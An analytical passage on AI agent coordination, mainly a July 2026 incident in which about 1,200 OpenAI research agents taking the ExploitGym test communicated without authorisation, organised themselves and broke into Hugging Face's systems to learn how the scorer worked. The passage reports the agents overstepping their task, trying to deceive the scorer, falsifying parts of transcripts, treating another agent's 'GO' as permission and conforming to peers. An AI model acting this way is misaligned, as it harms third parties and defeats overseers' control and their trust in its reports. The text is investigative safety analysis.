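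The alternative is to train a model to coordinate. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model decides how to divide a task and creates agents for the parts, an arrangement its announcement called a "self-directed agent swarm" (covered by Willison, 2026). Moonshot trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The training changed only the directing agent and kept the agents under it fixed. Without an added incentive, such a director tends to do everything in sequence, so Moonshot at first gave extra reward for working in parallel, then gradually shifted the reward to completing the task.

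A user of a model like this doesn't have to assign roles, but the division of labour is still not spontaneous, because the developer rewarded it in training. Its origin is harder to trace than if a prompt had appointed one lead and 999 helpers, because anyone can read the prompt, but a trained habit of appointing a lead shows up only in what the model does.

Learned coordination has also done well in a budget-matched test. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), teams learned from earlier collaborations how to assign roles, when each agent should contribute and what each should see. They trained on only 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level questions, then used the same strategies on new tests. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and physics problems.

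| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Strongest member with as much computation as the team | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team with learned strategies | 66.7% |

The third row counts a problem as solved if any member got it right alone. The team scored higher, so it must have solved some problems that every member had got wrong. Giving the best member more computation or choosing perfectly among the members' answers would not have achieved this. The result is much better evidence that interaction helps than the size of the mathematics teams. It also goes against the debate studies, where agents followed a fixed procedure and often scored lower than a simple vote.

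The gain varied widely between sets of problems. Across eight of them, it tended to be larger the better a team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect (rank correlation 0.90). Mathematics with a proof checker is the extreme case, because the checker lets every agent recognise a correct proof, even one it could not have found.

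## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

The companies that ran the large mathematics and software teams wanted their agents to cooperate, but in July 2026 OpenAI wanted tens of thousands of agents to take a test separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided work, took assignments from coordinators and made rules for one another, although no prompt had told them to.

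The test, ExploitGym, has 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, the agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. The instructions warned that agents would fail if they used any other method. During the run, about 700 of the agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

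### Two accounts of the same week

On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report. The same day, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

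The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI with the message board's records and about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July, though agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, and the agreed scope excluded how the model had learned its behaviour. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

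The volume of text was a bigger obstacle, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran the other 5% of the group. These analysis agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators were slow to notice, and their summaries may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

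### From a request for help to a coordinator

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas on a service that all the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, but the new board soon attracted far more traffic.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents delegated parts of their work. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the new agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from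 about 17% to 48%.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Other agents sent most of the assignments even at the coordinator's peak, so the group was not simply carrying out one member's plan.

One agent later became an important coordinator of the break-in, partly because it happened to have a large budget. OpenAI had given the agents different budgets, and an agent with a large one can outlast the others and has time to manage them. But unlike the turn order in the calendar group, a large budget did not determine who led, because other agents still had to accept its assignments.

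### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents adopted a few signals to avoid interfering with one another. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" to mark the agent responsible for a piece of work. Only about 5% of the messages that the investigators could classify were devoted to coordination, while about half shared information or ideas.

The signals sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but the team's rules allowed only the owner to write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied.

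Mailboxes show most clearly how a convention spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent opened an inbox. Within minutes, a fourth agent had inspected it, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

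The fourth agent copied the third, which is an example of interaction. The first two seem to have invented the mailbox separately, as one would expect from copies of the same model facing the same problem. Words such as "owner" and "veto" are common in human teams, so they were probably in the models' training data. As in the naming game, the agents may have recalled from training how to coordinate but still had to settle among themselves who would do what.

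The group organised itself in the sense used so far, because no prompt or person described the order that appeared. Its agents also responded to one another far more than Moltbook's did. At least 24,778 messages were replies that named a sender or recipient.

### Duplicated work, conflicts and refusals

The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work despite a HOLD, and one agent protested that another was blocking a shared queue with its programs and had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. After that, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

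The group also acted on a false belief about how it was scored. Within hours, it had found a way to work out the flag for any task. The agents thought they needed more than the flag because, according to the published description of ExploitGym, the scorer also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version checked only the flag. Any agent with the right flag could have passed by submitting it, so the agents' days of collective work on deceiving the scorer did not improve their scores. Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that reliable signatures do not make a group's beliefs accurate.

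Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. This is almost certain for some experiments, because the results came in after the agent's run had ended and only other agents could read them. But the group had not reached its main aim by 13 July, and the investigators find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Nobody has compared the group with separate agents given the same total budget.

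Some agents refused to take part in the break-in. One called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, at least briefly. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. These figures probably overstate how readily a typical agent would join, because they leave out most of the agents OpenAI had launched, which never found the board.

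### Why agents with separate tasks cooperated

Most of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the 898 in the test but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved before. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A general way past the scorer would have helped every stuck agent, which explains who joined and what they worked on, but not why a stuck agent would think of asking other agents for help.

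OpenAI attributes the habit to training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes they generalised this to settings without the tool. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or a test. Other agents found the notes and realised that they were not the only agents there. By May 2026, agents in training were using one such system as a message board.

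OpenAI's technical report adds that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication remained about equally common throughout, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This rise is better evidence for direct reinforcement than for generalisation from official teamwork. To test generalisation, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether it still tried to contact other agents, but the report includes no such comparison.

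Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, provide some indirect evidence by putting publicly available models into simplified versions of the incident, with a program playing the other agents. Asking another agent for help was the hardest behaviour to produce, but it became much more common when the researchers added a line to the system prompt saying that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents when helpful. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but being told about training is different from being trained, and the line also hints that collaboration is welcome. The result also depended strongly on the notes the researchers had planted.

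In a related test, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents only 2% of the time, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92% of the time and often shared its findings. This difference suggests that training strongly affects how much a model considers other agents.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the wiki to share answers to the web-search tasks they were working on. The investigators believe these agents were separate from the ExploitGym group. If so, agents can start looking for one another without any condition specific to ExploitGym.

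### Taking on another agent's goals

OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another. In its main example, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions did not authorise this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission, writing "GO authorization arrived!" in its reasoning, and carried on.

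The agent that posted GO had no authority to give permission. But its message reached the first agent as text, just as the user's instructions had, and a model trained to work in teams has learned to act on requests from teammates. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions. Adopting another agent's goal is therefore a weakness of individual agents, and the adopted goals can spread quickly through a group.

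Conformity probably contributed too. One agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The ExploitGym agents often had a reason to go against the majority, unlike the agents choosing between k and z, but most joined anyway.

### A tribe or a swarm?

Reports often called the group a swarm, as did some of the agents. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that it was a tribe. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without a leader or shared script. In Morris's account, human tribes developed in three steps: people imitated their peers, which produced norms; they emulated prestigious members, which produced ideals and sacrifice; and they preserved the ways of the past, which produced institutions. Among the agents, Morris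 sees norms in HOLD and VETO, sacrifice in the risky experiments, and institutions in the signatures.

"Tribe" describes the agents' behaviour better than "swarm", since they had named roles and explicit rules. But the timeline does not support Morris's further claim that the behaviour emerged in the same steps as in human evolution. On the first morning, before anyone had made a mailbox, agents were already taking risks for the group and handing notes to a successor. The agents could also have picked up tribal behaviour from their models' training text.

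Simon compares the agents to people in a disaster who lose their usual means of communication, gather on whatever channel still works and improvise rules there. The comparison fits the agents' situation, since they were stuck and had no approved way to contact anyone. But like Morris's, it is an analogy and does not identify what in the models produced the behaviour.

### Did the group have a goal of its own?

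The best candidate for a collective goal is finding a general way to get past the scorer. It counts as one only if agents pursued it even when doing so did not help with their own tasks.

One sign of a collective goal would be that members accepted losses to advance it. Many agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt but would help the others learn about the scorer. Suppose such an experiment raises every agent's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points but lowers the volunteer's own chance by 2 points. An agent that cares only about its own task will refuse, because its chance falls by 1.9 points overall, even though the experiment would add about 1.2 expected passes across 1,200 agents. Volunteering is therefore evidence of a collective goal only if the agent believes that the experiment would lower its own chance of passing.

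Many volunteers believed they had nothing to lose because they thought they had disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early, and agents acting as recruiters used this belief to persuade them. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run, then decided that its prospects were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high. Both decisions are what one would expect from agents that put their own tasks first.

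Other behaviour is harder to explain that way. One agent went ahead with an experiment that carried some risk to its own task, even though it reasoned that the results would help only the others, since its own run would be over. The investigators saw very few explicit trades and no free-riding, in which agents use what others find while working only for themselves. Self-interested agents would have had good reason to do both. This generosity may be a habit from official teamwork, where helping a teammate usually serves an agent's own task. These cases still count as pursuing a collective goal, because the definition concerns what guides the agents, not where they learned it.

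A collective goal might also outlast the members who first pursued it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents ranked as the most important coordinators of the break-in were all gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply. The loss of these coordinators could explain the fall, but so could the loss of many ordinary members at the same moment, or the break-in's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer. The number of messages per remaining agent would help to separate these causes, but the investigators do not report it.

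Some of the group's practices survived. On 13 July, another coordinator was active and 19 agents published keys for signing messages. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the signatures. A written record can preserve a practice without preserving the group's goal, since the later agents may have found the record useful for their own tasks.

Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, goes further and describes three successive civilisations, each arising from the remains of the last. This overstates the continuity between the first two. OpenAI erased the first board in early July, and PHASEONE10841 did not even know about the other board that agents had started earlier the same day. The link between the two groups was the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. A similar group could form again because the same model met the same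 kind of obstacle. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, calls the explanation for such swarms "relatively mundane", which seems right for how the group re-formed.

The evidence on how the group treated members who deviated is mixed. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. A norm could therefore restrain a member, but this one enforced an ethical limit that worked against the group's aim. Agents also pressed a reluctant volunteer to keep its promise to run a risky experiment, which served that aim. Yet agents could ignore requests to pause, and the reports describe no penalty for those that refused to join the break-in.

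Shared individual aims explain much of the rest. The investigators had an analysis agent classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the break-in during its busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
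| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. Either could help an agent with its own task. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that the published accounts disagree about motive, since Hugging Face concluded from its investigation that the agents were looking for solutions. Based on the table, both accounts seem partly right, although the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

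Helping peers ranked last, but 21 agents in 100 is not negligible. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the collective. These agents, and the volunteers who still had something to lose, are evidence that some members had a collective goal. This goal was limited because it grew out of the tasks OpenAI had set and most members could pursue it for their own reasons. Neither report describes a group aim that was ultimate and unrelated to passing the test.

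### What the prompts did and did not do

The prompts contained no instruction to form a group, appoint a coordinator or help other agents, but they still influenced what the group did. The instructions included a warning that other methods would fail, which gave the agents a reason to believe that the stricter scorer existed. This belief kept them working together after they had the right flags. Once an agent began reading the board, other agents' requests also became part of its prompt.

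A different prompt might have prevented much of the harm. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the system prompt and scaffold from OpenAI's public products than with the short, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The OpenAI technical report calls these experiments preliminary. They changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

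They also measured misconduct rather than organisation. Agents that probe their surroundings less would probably find fewer messages from other agents, so a group would be less likely to form. But an agent could follow the production prompt's rules about other people's systems and still ask other agents for help.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could separate these effects. They rebuild reported incidents offline in two versions that differ only in the suspected cause. Across their replications, current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

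OpenAI could do the same with whole groups in a sealed environment. One group would get the original prompt, one only the production prompt and one only the production scaffold. A fourth would get the original prompt but only tasks that models have solved before. If its agents still sought one another out, a shared impossible problem could not be the main cause. The researchers should also truthfully tell some agents that they can still pass, then offer them a risky experiment that can help only other agents. Volunteering would then be much stronger evidence of a collective goal than it was in July, when many of the volunteers thought they had already failed.
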